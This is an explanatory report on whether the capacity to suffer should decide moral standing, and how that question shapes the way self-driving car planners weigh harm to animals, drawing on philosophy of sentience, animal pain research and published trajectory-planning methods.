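# The capacity to suffer as the test of moral standing in machine ethics, and what it means for self-driving cars

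## What moral standing is and how a self-driving car chooses

Machine ethics is the study of how to make decision-making machines behave morally. The self-driving car is one of its standard subjects because it constantly makes decisions on public roads that could injure someone. For example, a dog might run out from between parked cars on a town street as a self-driving car approaches at 50 km/h, with a van following too close behind. The software can brake hard, which may spare the dog but may also cause the van to hit the back of the car. It can also swerve towards the oncoming lane or the pavement, or drive on and hit the dog.

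A passenger hardly has time to take over. People already decided most of what the car will do when they designed and trained its software and chose how fast it should drive on a street like this one. Whether they should have considered the dog, and for whose sake, is a question about moral standing.

### Standing, patients and agents

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, and not only because someone else cares about it. If you smash up another person's car without permission, you wrong the owner. *What is sentience?*, a philosophical article on why feeling matters morally, uses this example to separate duties *regarding* a thing from duties *to* it. We have duties regarding cars, but no one has shown that we have duties to them.

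If dogs lack moral standing, hitting one is bad only because its owner will grieve, a passenger will be upset or the car will need repairs. If the dog is a stray and nobody is upset, only the damage to the car matters. If dogs have moral standing, the harm to the stray also counts, whether or not anyone cares about it.

A moral patient is a being with moral standing, which means others can wrong it. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Most adult humans are both. A baby is a patient but not an agent. If dogs have moral standing, the same is true of them, since we can wrong a dog but don't blame it for running into the road.

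In this report, sentience means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and the capacity to suffer is the capacity for the bad ones. Some writers use the word more widely. *Sentience, Moral Relevance of* records both the narrower use, common in ethics, which covers the ability to feel pain and pleasure, and the wider use, which covers the ability to have any feeling or sensation, including sights and sounds. A creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be sentient only in the wider sense, and it could not suffer.

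The engineering term "perception" can also mislead readers. Engineers use it for the part of the software that finds objects in the camera image. In *What is sentience?*, perceiving presupposes consciousness, which means that there is something it feels like to be the perceiver. The engineering term does not imply this. A perception module measures and computes, and a car may have an excellent one without feeling anything.

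People often run together two questions about machines. One is how a machine should treat others. The other is whether anyone can wrong the machine. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) is a fair example. It quotes a definition of machine ethics that Anderson and Anderson gave in 2007, as the field "concerned with the consequences of machine behavior towards human users and other machines". It then gives the field's central question as what it takes for an artificial entity to be a "moral agent/patient". The slash joins two quite different things. (The 2007 definition also has no place for the dog, which is neither a user nor a machine.)

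Whether we can wrong a machine and how the machine should treat others are separate questions. A car with no inner life can still kill a dog, so somebody has to decide how it should behave around dogs. A robot that could suffer, but was bolted to a bench and made no important decisions, would raise only the question of whether we could wrong it. Today's cars seem to be like the first case. *What is sentience?* allows that a car has "functional interests" in the thin sense that some things help it work and others stop it working. But the car is not a subject that could mind either way.

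We can ask how a car should behave without holding it responsible for what it does. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) argues that machines can avoid moral mistakes in their dealings with people without being moral agents. In *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) finds it absurd to give a car the duty not to kill anyone, but not at all absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. On this view, the people who built the car bear the duties in the scene with the dog.

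The two questions overlap in one case that matters for the car's design. Suppose a small delivery robot rolls into the road where the dog was. How the car should treat the robot depends partly on whether anyone can wrong the robot. The public debate over artificial systems mostly assumes that this depends on whether they are sentient. *Artificial Persons* (2026) documents this assumption on both sides of the debate and rejects it.

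### How the software picks a path

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, gives a worked example of the planning module, with explicit ethical assumptions and publicly available code. With the dog in the road, such a system would go through roughly these steps.

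1. The sensors collect raw data: cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The perception module finds the objects in the data, sorts them into classes such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, and estimates where each one is and how fast it is moving. The dog is now a box with a label and a velocity.
2. The prediction module forecasts where everything will go over the next few seconds. The Munich planner uses a neural network for this, which gives a most likely path for each road user and a spread of uncertainty around it. The dog might stop, carry on or turn back. The van might brake late.
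3. The planner generates many candidate paths for the car. A path here includes the speed along it, so that braking hard in a straight line and braking gently in a straight line are two different candidates.
4. The planner scores each candidate. For every road user it estimates how probable a collision is and how severe the harm would be, and multiplies the two to get a risk. It adds costs for discomfort and for lost time.
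5. The planner takes the candidate with the lowest score, and the control module turns it into steering, throttle and braking. One time step later the whole cycle starts again.

Researchers outside Munich use the same core method. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) proposes multiplying the probability of a collision by its harm and selecting the path with the least risk.

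Real planners add other steps to this process. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts candidate paths into levels of validity before comparing their scores, partly by checking each path against a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed that maximum, the car stays behind them, even if overtaking would save time. The planner considers paths that failed only when no path passes, and then it compares them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and lost time. The risk score includes the total risk, how evenly a path spreads that risk, and how bad the worst outcome would be.

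Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to estimate harm. They fitted a curve that gives the chance of serious injury based on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. One version covers people inside a vehicle and another covers people on foot or on a bicycle, and the software can use both without understanding what an injury is.

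So "brake, swerve or drive on" is a human description of what the car does. It resembles the trolley problem in philosophy, in which a bystander must choose, once, between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and diverting it to kill one. Roff objects to applying the trolley problem to cars because the bystander knows exactly what each choice will bring, whereas a car makes a long series of small choices on incomplete information. She expected cars to rely on a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the system observes only part of the state of the world and picks actions for the reward it can expect from them over time. With the dog, the software might brake moderately for a few tenths of a second, detect that the dog has stopped, and ease off. The dog's death and the van's collision were never certain, and the probability of each changed from one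 time step to the next.

### Where the values enter

Designers make the moral judgments when they choose the numbers and categories that those steps rely on, and they choose nearly all of these long before any emergency. The steps themselves don't look much like moral judgments.

If a designer gives the software object classes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and one more for everything else, neither the planner nor any later step can tell a dog from a cardboard box of the same size. Digital Trends quotes the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel as saying he would like cars to brake for toads and hedgehogs. Before a car can do that deliberately, someone has to decide to give hedgehogs their own label and collect enough pictures of them to train the classifier.

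The omission is clearest in the severity figures. The Munich scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means a collision harms no human. A collision that kills a dog but hurts nobody in the car or the van therefore scores 0, the same as hitting an empty bag. The planner may well avoid the dog anyway, but only because hitting a large animal endangers the passengers.

To their credit, Geisslinger and colleagues are open about choices of this kind. They leave out age and gender, and they put personal injury ahead of property damage, which they do not count at all. They also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. Even if one agrees with all of these decisions, they are moral decisions that people made when designing the system.

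Speed is easier to overlook. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and rules on following distance already work as risk thresholds, because they implicitly set how much danger is acceptable in exchange for traffic flow. A car that accepted no risk of collision would never move off, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 50 km/h needs nearly three times the distance to brake as one doing 30. If designers had chosen 30 for the street, the dog might have crossed unharmed and the van might have had no reason to brake hard. For animals in particular, the choice of speed may well matter more than anything the planner does in the last second.

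Many newer systems no longer have all these numbers written down in one place. In end-to-end driving, designers train the whole system together, from sensor data to steering and braking. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced everything between the cameras and the controls, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with one neural network. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the term now covers a range of designs, many of which keep a good deal of internal structure that training organises around the final driving behaviour.

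A driving network acquires its values through training, which Nebot and Berrio Perez divide into two stages. In the first, the network learns to copy competent human drivers and tends to pick up human-style biases too. If the drivers in the data usually brake for dogs and usually don't for toads, the network will probably do the same, even though nobody decided that it should. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the designers reward the outcomes they want, often in simulated scenes that would be rare or dangerous on a real road. Nebot and Berrio Perez list collision avoidance, correct yielding, stability, legality and minimal human intervention among those outcomes. Someone still has to decide whether running over a hedgehog counts as a collision.

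To change how the car treats animals, a designer would have to change the driving data, the reward, or the tests that an updated model must pass before release, in which engineers can rank the model's proposed paths against set criteria. This is less direct than editing a severity figure, and the result is harder to check. But designers of both kinds of system must still decide how the car should treat animals.

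### The proposal and its steps

One answer to that question is that a machine that makes decisions should take into account every being that can suffer, whatever its species and whatever it is made of. On this view, each such being should count in proportion to how much it can suffer.

Someone who had to build this into a car would need to do the following:

1. Decide who counts, and settle whether the capacity to suffer is the right test.
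2. Find out which of the animals that turn up on roads can suffer and which of them the car can detect, and ask whether any robot could suffer as well.
3. Give each kind of being a moral weight, the number by which the software multiplies harm to it, with a human set at 1.
4. Put the weights into the scoring of paths and compute a decision.
5. Decide which trade-offs to rule out, for instance whether any number of dogs could ever outweigh a person.
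6. Check the result against the law and against what the public will accept.

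## Deciding who counts by the capacity to suffer

In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the capacity to suffer as a test of moral standing, in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He began with slavery, arguing that dark skin does not justify leaving someone at the mercy of a tormentor. He then considered whether a lack of reason or speech could justify it, and observed that a grown horse or dog has more of both than a month-old baby. He concluded that the question to ask is "Can they suffer?" In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch credits the footnote with bringing a wide audience to the idea that a being needs neither language nor rationality to matter morally.

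### The argument in five steps

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made a full argument out of this in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and *Practical Ethics*. In outline it goes like this:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Like interests count alike, unless there is a morally relevant difference between the beings that have them.
3. Species is not a relevant difference.
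4. Reason and language are not relevant differences either, because some humans lack them and their suffering still counts.
5. So the suffering of any being that can suffer counts, which is to say that the being has moral standing.

Singer illustrates the first step with a stone and a mouse. A child who kicks a stone along the road does not affect its welfare, because a stone has none. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented, because it would suffer. Hardly anyone disputes this step, though people disagree about which animals it covers.

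The second step is Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests. It requires only that equal degrees of suffering count equally, no matter which being suffers. It does not give a dog a claim to a vote, because a dog has no interest in voting. Nor does it imply that a dog suffers as much as a person in the same crash.

For the third step, Singer compares speciesism with racism. A racist gives more weight to the interests of his own race when they clash with those of another, and a speciesist does the same with species. The comparison doesn't prove the point by itself, because someone could answer that humans owe each other a kind of loyalty, as members of a family do. But loyalty to my family lets me put my own child first without letting me ignore a stranger's broken leg. Loyalty to humans might therefore justify giving the dog's suffering less weight than a person's, but it can't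 justify ignoring it.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. A baby in a pram cannot speak or reason about right and wrong, and neither can some adults with profound intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia. If moral standing depended on the ability to reason, the designers of a car would owe the baby nothing directly. They would have to make the car avoid the pram for the parents' sake, much as they might make it avoid a dog for its owner's.

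People who want to keep the test of reason usually try to protect these humans in some other way. They say that the baby will reason one day and that the man with dementia once did, but neither reply covers someone who never could reason and never will. The usual reply in her case is that she belongs to a species whose members normally reason, which makes species the deciding factor again. Singer gives a much simpler explanation, that hurting her is wrong because she suffers. Very few people are willing to deny that we owe her anything directly, though no argument will force those who do to change their minds.

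### Sufficient or necessary

The argument's conclusion is that the capacity to suffer is *sufficient* for moral standing, so anything that has it counts. A stronger claim is that the capacity is also *necessary*, so nothing without it counts. Sentientism normally combines the two. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) defines it as the view that "all and only" sentient individuals have moral status. The five steps support the claim that all sentient individuals have moral status, but not the claim that only they do.

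Singer argues separately for "only", on the grounds that a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to take into account. But we naturally say that water is in a plant's interest, and many environmental ethicists think that all living things have moral standing. Sentientists reply that a plant has no point of view from which anything could be better or worse. This comes close to assuming what they set out to show, although every justification has to stop somewhere. They also reply, more practically, that if someone claims to weigh the interests of plants but always decides against the plants, nobody could tell her apart from a person who ignores plants altogether.

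DeGrazia is more cautious in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*. He thinks sentience is enough for having interests but leaves open whether it is required, since a creature might have experiences without finding any of them pleasant or unpleasant.

The claim that only beings with the capacity to suffer have moral standing is harder to defend than it needs to be, because it leaves out pleasure. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of pleasant experiences. If moral standing strictly required the capacity to suffer, hers would depend on whatever traces of distress she has left, which is absurd. Anyone who wants to defend the claim should base it on sentience as a whole.

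The claim that all beings that can suffer count morally gives a car's designer a reason to include the dog in the score, while the claim that only those beings count gives a reason to leave out the hedge and the litter bin. A designer who accepts the first claim but doubts the second can program the car to avoid hurting dogs and keep the list open for later additions. The instruction to take account of every being that can suffer depends only on the first claim.

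Sentience may also be too indefinite to decide who counts. *Ethics Without Sentience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the philosopher Kammerer's case for this. He says we identify consciousness by looking into our own minds, and then ask whether another creature's inner processes resemble ours closely enough. That resemblance could be neural or functional, and nothing settles which we mean. In some cases, then, there may be no fact about whether a creature is conscious, even if we knew every physical detail. Kammerer thinks moral status cannot be indeterminate in this way, because moral decisions would then rest on an arbitrary choice of words.

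I find it hard to see why moral status must have a clear boundary. Childhood has no sharp end, and we still have duties to children.

The argument bites hardest where neural and functional resemblance come apart, as they would in a robot. A dog resembles us in both ways.

### Turning the criterion into an instruction for machines

David Cooper, who describes himself as an independent builder of artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), proposed one way to do this on the discussion forum LessWrong. His post, *Computational Morality (Part 1)*, starts from a thought experiment in which you will have to live the life of everyone your decision affects, one after another. You would then avoid any action that harmed you more in one life than it benefited you in another. Cooper extends this to all sentient beings, including animals and any visiting aliens,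 though he doesn't conclude that a worm's life matters as much as a human's.

The machine that applies the rule would have no feelings of its own, which Cooper sees as an advantage because it would have no interests to favour. It would use a database of knowledge about feelings to estimate how much harm and pleasure each available action would cause. Then it would choose the least harmful action, while allowing harm that makes possible a greater pleasure for the one who suffers it. For strangers it would use averages, and it would adjust them as it learned about individuals. It would follow the same procedure for every species, with different figures for each.

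In a note at the end of the post, Cooper remarks on its negative score and offers his sympathy to the people who voted it down. One commenter asked whether he knew that many people have a radically different view of what morality is, and gave him a list of basic terms in moral philosophy to look up. The commenter also rejected the principle that all sentient beings are equally important, saying it was contrary to his own values. Cooper answered that if a favourite relative came back as a rat, you would want people to treat the rat well. He later wrote in *Computational Morality Part 3* that the objections seemed to rest on faulty ideas.

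A low forum score doesn't refute an argument, and some of the hostility was probably a response to Cooper's tone. But another commenter rightly objected that it is not trivial to say which beings are sentient, what counts as suffering, or how much of it there is. Cooper replied that a machine could still do the best job possible with the knowledge available. To collect that knowledge, he suggested, for example, asking people who have had shingles how it compares with a cold. Animals can't answer such questions, so for those on a road, somebody has to fill in the database by other means before the procedure can start, and this is most of the difficulty.

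Adrià Moret makes a more ambitious proposal in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He modifies Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligent machine the goal of doing what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. Moret's version, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, replaces "humans" with all sentient beings, present and future.

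Moret argues mainly by analogy. Suppose the machine served only the considered wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built it. Those people might, on reflection, want to treat everyone else well, but nobody left out should have to rely on that. Moret thinks animals face the same problem when the machine serves only humans, and a worse version of it, because people tend to care less about those who are unlike them. Factory farming shows how little they can care. He adds that a powerful civilisation that disregarded animals and digital minds could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

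The machine would build a detailed model of each mind and work out what that mind would want under better conditions. It would change only the models, not the beings themselves. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and would add future beings once they existed. If the machine instead aimed to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could meet that goal easily by creating huge numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes.

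Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's improved wishes would look like. He also accepts that other considerations could outweigh his reasons, so he does not claim that anyone should, all things considered, try to build such a system. No car could run this procedure, and a car hardly needs it, since a dog's preference not to be hit is obvious without extrapolation.

Moret argues that designers cannot leave it to the machine to work out whose interests to include, and this point does apply to cars. Nobody can expect the Munich planner, for instance, to add animals to its severity scale by itself.

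### Rival criteria and what they would change

Replacing the capacity to suffer with most other tests of moral standing would barely change how a self-driving car should treat dogs and hedgehogs, because the tests differ mainly on the moral standing of machines.

Chalmers accepts that the capacity for pleasure or suffering is enough for moral standing, but he denies that it is necessary. His example is the "philosophical Vulcan", named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. It is a conscious being that perceives, thinks and pursues goals such as advancing science, but never feels anything good or bad. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's.

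Chalmers concedes that this starts as something of a brute intuition, so he adds an argument. He considers a person whose joys and sorrows are all extremely faint. If she matters as much as anyone else, it would be odd if losing those last traces of feeling made her worthless. If she matters only a little, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he also finds monstrous.

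The philosopher Declan Smithies replies that a being without pleasure or displeasure has no real desires, and so no interests. Chalmers answers that neuroscientists distinguish systems for wanting from systems for liking, and think each can operate without the other. Smithies also asks about a blob on the sea floor that has an occasional experience of brightness and nothing else. If consciousness is enough, the blob has moral standing. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to accept that but isn't sure, and if he had to give it up, he would require conscious thought or agency instead. Either way, the Vulcan is a strong case against the claim that only beings that can suffer have moral standing.

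Chalmers's view would change little on the road. He thinks feelings of pleasure and pain are among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolution, so nearly any conscious animal can probably suffer. A delivery robot could be an exception, because he thinks engineers may build machines that consciously perceive and think before they build any that feel pain. His view would require a car to take such a robot into account.

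The philosopher Shepherd argued in 2023 that even consciousness may not be necessary for moral standing. Veit and Browning answer three of his arguments in *Defending Sentientism*.

The first argument uses illusionism, the theory that the private felt qualities philosophers attribute to experience do not exist. Shepherd argues that if illusionism were true, nobody would be conscious, so a test that required consciousness would leave nobody with moral standing. Veit and Browning reply that illusionists accept that consciousness and suffering exist and reject only a particular theory of what they are. This reply seems right, and it defeats the argument.

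Shepherd's second argument is that we cannot imagine value without consciousness because the two always occur together in us, which may be a limit of our imagination. Veit and Browning reply that critics still need to explain why an evaluation that nobody feels should matter morally. They are right that no one has done so convincingly, but their reply shifts the burden of proof to the critics more than it answers the suspicion that our imagination is limited.

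The third argument is that knowledge or achievement might be good for a being whether or not it is conscious. Veit and Browning object that such lists of goods also rest on intuition. They also say that the argument conflates what makes a life go well with whose life counts. Someone can think that knowledge makes a life better and that only conscious beings have lives that matter.

A car's planner is a useful test of Shepherd's case against requiring consciousness for moral standing. The planner rates some paths as worse than others many times a minute, but no one supposes that it feels anything. If evaluation without feeling were enough, the planner would itself deserve consideration in its calculations. According to Veit and Browning, Shepherd gives no positive account of what should replace consciousness, beyond a tentative suggestion about cognitive sophistication, so designers do not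 yet have a rival rule to program.

A broader view grants moral standing to any being that has interests, and holds that feeling is only one source of interests. It is wrong to stamp on the foot of someone who cannot feel pain, because she has an interest in what happens to her body, and it is also wrong to take degrading photographs of a patient who will never know. Defenders of this view extend moral standing to any machine intelligent and autonomous enough to form desires about the course of its own existence.

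The examples show that someone can be harmed without feeling pain. They give weaker support to the claim that a being with no feelings can have moral standing, because the woman who feels no pain can still be humiliated or happy. Without those feelings too, she would be Chalmers's Vulcan. If she also lacked consciousness, the sentientist would ask how her interests differ from the plant's interest in water.

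Dogs have interests on any account, so the car would treat them the same way. It might also have to consider the interests of a robot that set its own goals. Engineers call the car "autonomous" because it drives without a human at the wheel, but that alone would not give it moral standing, since the interests view requires a machine that decides for itself what to pursue.

**Rational capacities.** *Artificial Persons* revives a version of the test that Bentham rejected, but for a narrower purpose. It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a full and equal member of society if they had two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. *Artificial Persons* argues that neither power requires sentience, so a machine without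 feelings could in principle have both and would then be a person, with claims on the rest of us.

A sentientist will object that this misses what matters most, which is whether the machine can suffer. The paper answers that we would seriously wrong a person, human or artificial, by treating them only as a subject of pleasures and pains. That is a good point about what we owe to persons, but it doesn't show that non-persons have no standing, and the paper allows that our duties to animals might rest on sentience. On this reading, the two criteria can both hold, one for membership of a political community and the other for protection from harm.

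The dog therefore keeps whatever protection it had. A robot with both powers would have a claim closer to a pedestrian's, though not necessarily the same one, because *Artificial Persons* rejects identical treatment for beings whose conditions of survival differ so much. For instance, a robot that could resume its life from a stored copy might lose far less in a collision than a human would. In the paper's view, current AI systems do not have the two powers, and future ones will not acquire them unless someone deliberately designs them to.

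**Relations.** All of these views base a being's moral standing on some property it has. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2013) doubts both premises of the usual argument: that an entity has a certain property, and that anything with that property has moral standing. We cannot directly observe another being's capacity to suffer, and we cannot look up which properties confer standing.

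Coeckelbergh also points to elderly people who stroke and talk to Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, even though they know it is a machine. On the usual approach, this can only be a mistake. He prefers to start from the encounter, and holds that "what matters, morally speaking, is how the entity appears". On his account, moral standing arises from relations between beings, and from the history and culture in which people meet them. David Gunkel, whose work Coeckelbergh discusses, takes a similar view and connects it with the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when we come face to face with another being and have to respond.

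Coeckelbergh is right that we can be wrong about who suffers. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, as in Moret's rule of including any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, but it is not much of a reason to stop asking who suffers. The relational view also has trouble with the stray dog, which has no owner and which the driver sees for half a second, because whether being hit hurts the dog does not depend on whether anyone has a relationship with it.

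Coeckelbergh's relational approach is the one rival to the suffering test that could change how a car treats animals. He wants people to judge particular cases in the situations where they arise, and he warns against turning relations into one more fixed property. A crude version of the approach, which he does not propose, would give more protection to creatures that people feel close to. A pet on a lead would come before a stray, a hedgehog before a rat, and perhaps a much-loved robot before an animal. A car's designers have to settle its behaviour before it meets an animal, so the most they could take from him is advice about whom to consult.

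## Animals on the road, which can suffer and which a car can detect

A designer who accepts the capacity to suffer as the test has to find out which animals can suffer. Nobody can observe a hedgehog's experiences, so the evidence is indirect, and it is weaker for animals less closely related to us. The designer also has to know which animals the car can detect early enough to respond. A toad, for example, may well be able to suffer but be too small for the car to detect.

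### Pain and reflexes

In nociception, specialised nerve endings detect injury, or heat, pressure or chemicals that are about to cause it. Pain is the unpleasant experience that often follows. Nociception can trigger movement before pain, or without it. If you touch a hot pan, nerves in your spinal cord pull your hand away before you feel anything, and someone with a severed spinal cord may jerk a foot back from a pinprick without feeling it. Most animals with a nervous system have some form of nociception, so a flinch is weak evidence that an animal suffers.

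Researchers therefore look for responses that a reflex would not explain. Jonathan Birch and colleagues drew up a widely used checklist in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), when the British government was considering whether to bring octopuses, crabs and their relatives under animal welfare law. The checklist has eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage.
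2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It weighs the threat of injury against the chance of a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending the particular spot that hurts.
7. It learns to associate new signals with harm, which goes beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
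8. When injured, it values painkillers, for instance by seeking out a place where it received one.

Birch and colleagues graded the evidence that each group of animals is sentient by counting the criteria they were confident the group met. Seven or more counted as very strong evidence, and five or six as strong. The evidence was very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. Parliament then included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

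Two experiments illustrate the criteria. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs in a less preferred type of shell were more likely to get out than crabs in a preferred type, whereas a simple reflex would have driven them out of both equally. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021), Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses later avoided the chamber where they had received the injection and came to prefer one where a local anaesthetic had given them relief. Uninjured octopuses developed no preference for the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic.

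Crabs might do all this without feeling anything, and no experiment on behaviour can rule that out. We can't rule it out for other people either, but we infer that they feel pain because their responses and the way their nerves work resemble ours. Crabs resemble us less, so the inference is weaker for them.

### From dogs to insects

The evidence of suffering is strongest for mammals. A dog's nervous system is built on the same plan as ours, an injured dog limps and guards the wound, and painkillers reduce this behaviour. The same is true of the foxes, deer, hedgehogs and rats found on roads. Much of what we know about pain in mammals comes from experiments on rats, even though people sometimes doubt that rats suffer as dogs do.

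Birds lack the layered cortex that mammals have, but other parts of their brains seem to do similar work, so its absence is a weaker reason to doubt that they can suffer than it once seemed. McGeown and colleagues, in *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999), found that lame chickens crossed an obstacle course faster after a dose of painkiller. This suggests that pain was slowing them, since the drug should have made little difference to purely mechanical lameness.

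Scientists have studied reptiles and amphibians much less. Balaskó and Cabanac (1998) offered young iguanas ordinary food in a warm spot and tastier food in a cold one, and the lizards made fewer trips for the tastier food as the cold grew worse. This suggests that they weigh the pleasure of food against the discomfort of cold. Frogs wipe acid off their skin, and opioids make them slower to do it. But a frog without a brain still wipes off acid, so the wiping alone doesn't show that frogs can suffer.

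Opinion on insects has shifted. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons and colleagues let bees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the hot feeders when all the sugar water was equally sweet, but tolerated the heat when the hot feeders were sweeter. In a separate review the same year, Gibbons and colleagues judged that adult flies and cockroaches met six of Birch's eight criteria. But Eisemann and colleagues had pointed out in 1984 that insects will put full weight on a crushed leg and that a locust may go on eating while a mantis eats it, which is hard to reconcile with anything much like our pain.

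The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which many scientists and philosophers signed, is a fair summary of the field's position. The signatories find strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. For reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, including crabs and insects, they claim only "a realistic possibility". A declaration is not itself evidence, and conscious experience is a slightly broader category than suffering. Still, a designer could reasonably treat the capacity to suffer as settled in mammals and birds, probable in other vertebrates, slightly less probable in crabs, and an open question in insects.

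### What to do about the doubtful cases

Jeff Sebo, in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), compares several policies for treating beings that may be sentient. For a car, the options are to apply precaution, set a cut-off, or weight each animal's interests by the probability that it is sentient.

Birch has argued that uncertainty about an animal's sentience is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures to protect it. One credible sign of sentience in a single species would be enough to extend protection to its whole order. Moret's similar rule includes any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. These precautionary rules protect frogs and crabs without waiting decades for better experiments. The burden on road users depends on what the designer has the car do for these animals. Driving more slowly past a pond on the few wet spring nights when toads cross delays passengers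 only a little, but braking hard for every toad would expose them and the driver behind to a known danger.

The designer could instead set a cut-off and include only animals that are more likely than not to be sentient. Engineers could then train and test a classifier on a short, fixed list. The drawback is that all the mistakes would affect the animals just below the cut-off. If the best estimate were 55 per cent for lizards and 45 per cent for frogs, the car would protect lizards fully and frogs not at all, even though the evidence for the two is nearly the same. It would also ignore a thousand frogs just as it would ignore one.

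**Counting by probability.** The software multiplies the harm to an animal by the chance that it can suffer. If crabs have an even chance, running over 300 of them is as bad as running over 150 animals that certainly can suffer and are harmed as much. This avoids a sharp line between animals that count and animals that don't, but it needs probabilities that nobody can measure. It also means that very large numbers of animals can dominate the total, even if each is unlikely to be able to suffer. If a summer drive kills 1,000 insects and each has a 1 per cent chance of being able to suffer, the drive counts as killing ten insects that certainly can, and the total grows with every mile. Whether this should stop anyone from driving depends on how much one insect could suffer, which is a question about moral weights.

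A designer can use different policies at different stages. Precaution makes sense when choosing which animals the software should learn to recognise, because adding a label takes fairly little effort and the car can't deliberately protect an animal it has no label for. Probabilities make more sense when the planner compares paths, because protecting one creature may endanger another.

### Singer and Tse on an old problem with a new solution

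In 2022, Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse applied Singer's view to AI. They argue that companies are responsible for the foreseeable effects of their systems, that harm to any being capable of suffering matters, and that AI already affects enormous numbers of animals. Some systems are designed to deal with animals, such as those that monitor chickens in factory farms. Others encounter animals by accident, as self-driving cars do. Still others affect animals indirectly, as when a recommendation algorithm spreads videos of animal cruelty and creates demand for more.

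Singer and Tse found little attention to animals in AI ethics. They reviewed 68 published statements of AI ethics, and only two could be read as covering animals, because they mentioned "sentient beings". Of the 71 university courses they also looked at, one touched on wildlife conservation and none considered the welfare of individual animals.

Loss, Will and Marra estimated in *Estimation of Bird-Vehicle Collision Mortality on U.S. Roads* (2014) that vehicles kill between 89 million and 340 million birds a year in the United States. The range is wide because surveys are few, scavengers carry off bodies, and searchers miss many of the rest. Abra and colleagues estimated that vehicles in the Brazilian state of São Paulo kill 39,605 medium-sized and large mammals a year, a figure that excludes small mammals, birds, reptiles and frogs. Singer and Tse describe how some victims, with crushed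 hindquarters or internal injuries, drag themselves into the bushes and take hours or days to die.

Human drivers have always hit animals, so one could object that a self-driving car that does the same creates no new problem. The first of Singer and Tse's two answers is that this was always a problem, and people ignored it. Drivers could have driven more slowly, or stayed off the road at dusk when many animals are about, but they rarely considered either.

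Singer and Tse's second answer is that the technology changes what we can reasonably demand. A person who sees a fox half a second too late has an excuse, but the makers of a self-driving car lose that excuse if its better sensors and faster reactions would have let it respond in time. They concede that this may not be possible yet. Once it is, they think it would be "morally indefensible" for companies to pass up a large reduction in animal suffering that places little burden on humans. They consider the matter urgent because self-driving is probably the last form of driving, and if the public gets used to robot cars that hit animals as often as human drivers do, that acceptance may be hard to reverse.

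The argument is good as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the phrase "at little cost". Braking hard for the fox may harm other road users, as with the van behind the car in our opening example, while spotting it earlier does not. The new responsibility is therefore clearest for measures that take effect long before an emergency, such as better sensors, wider training data and lower speeds.

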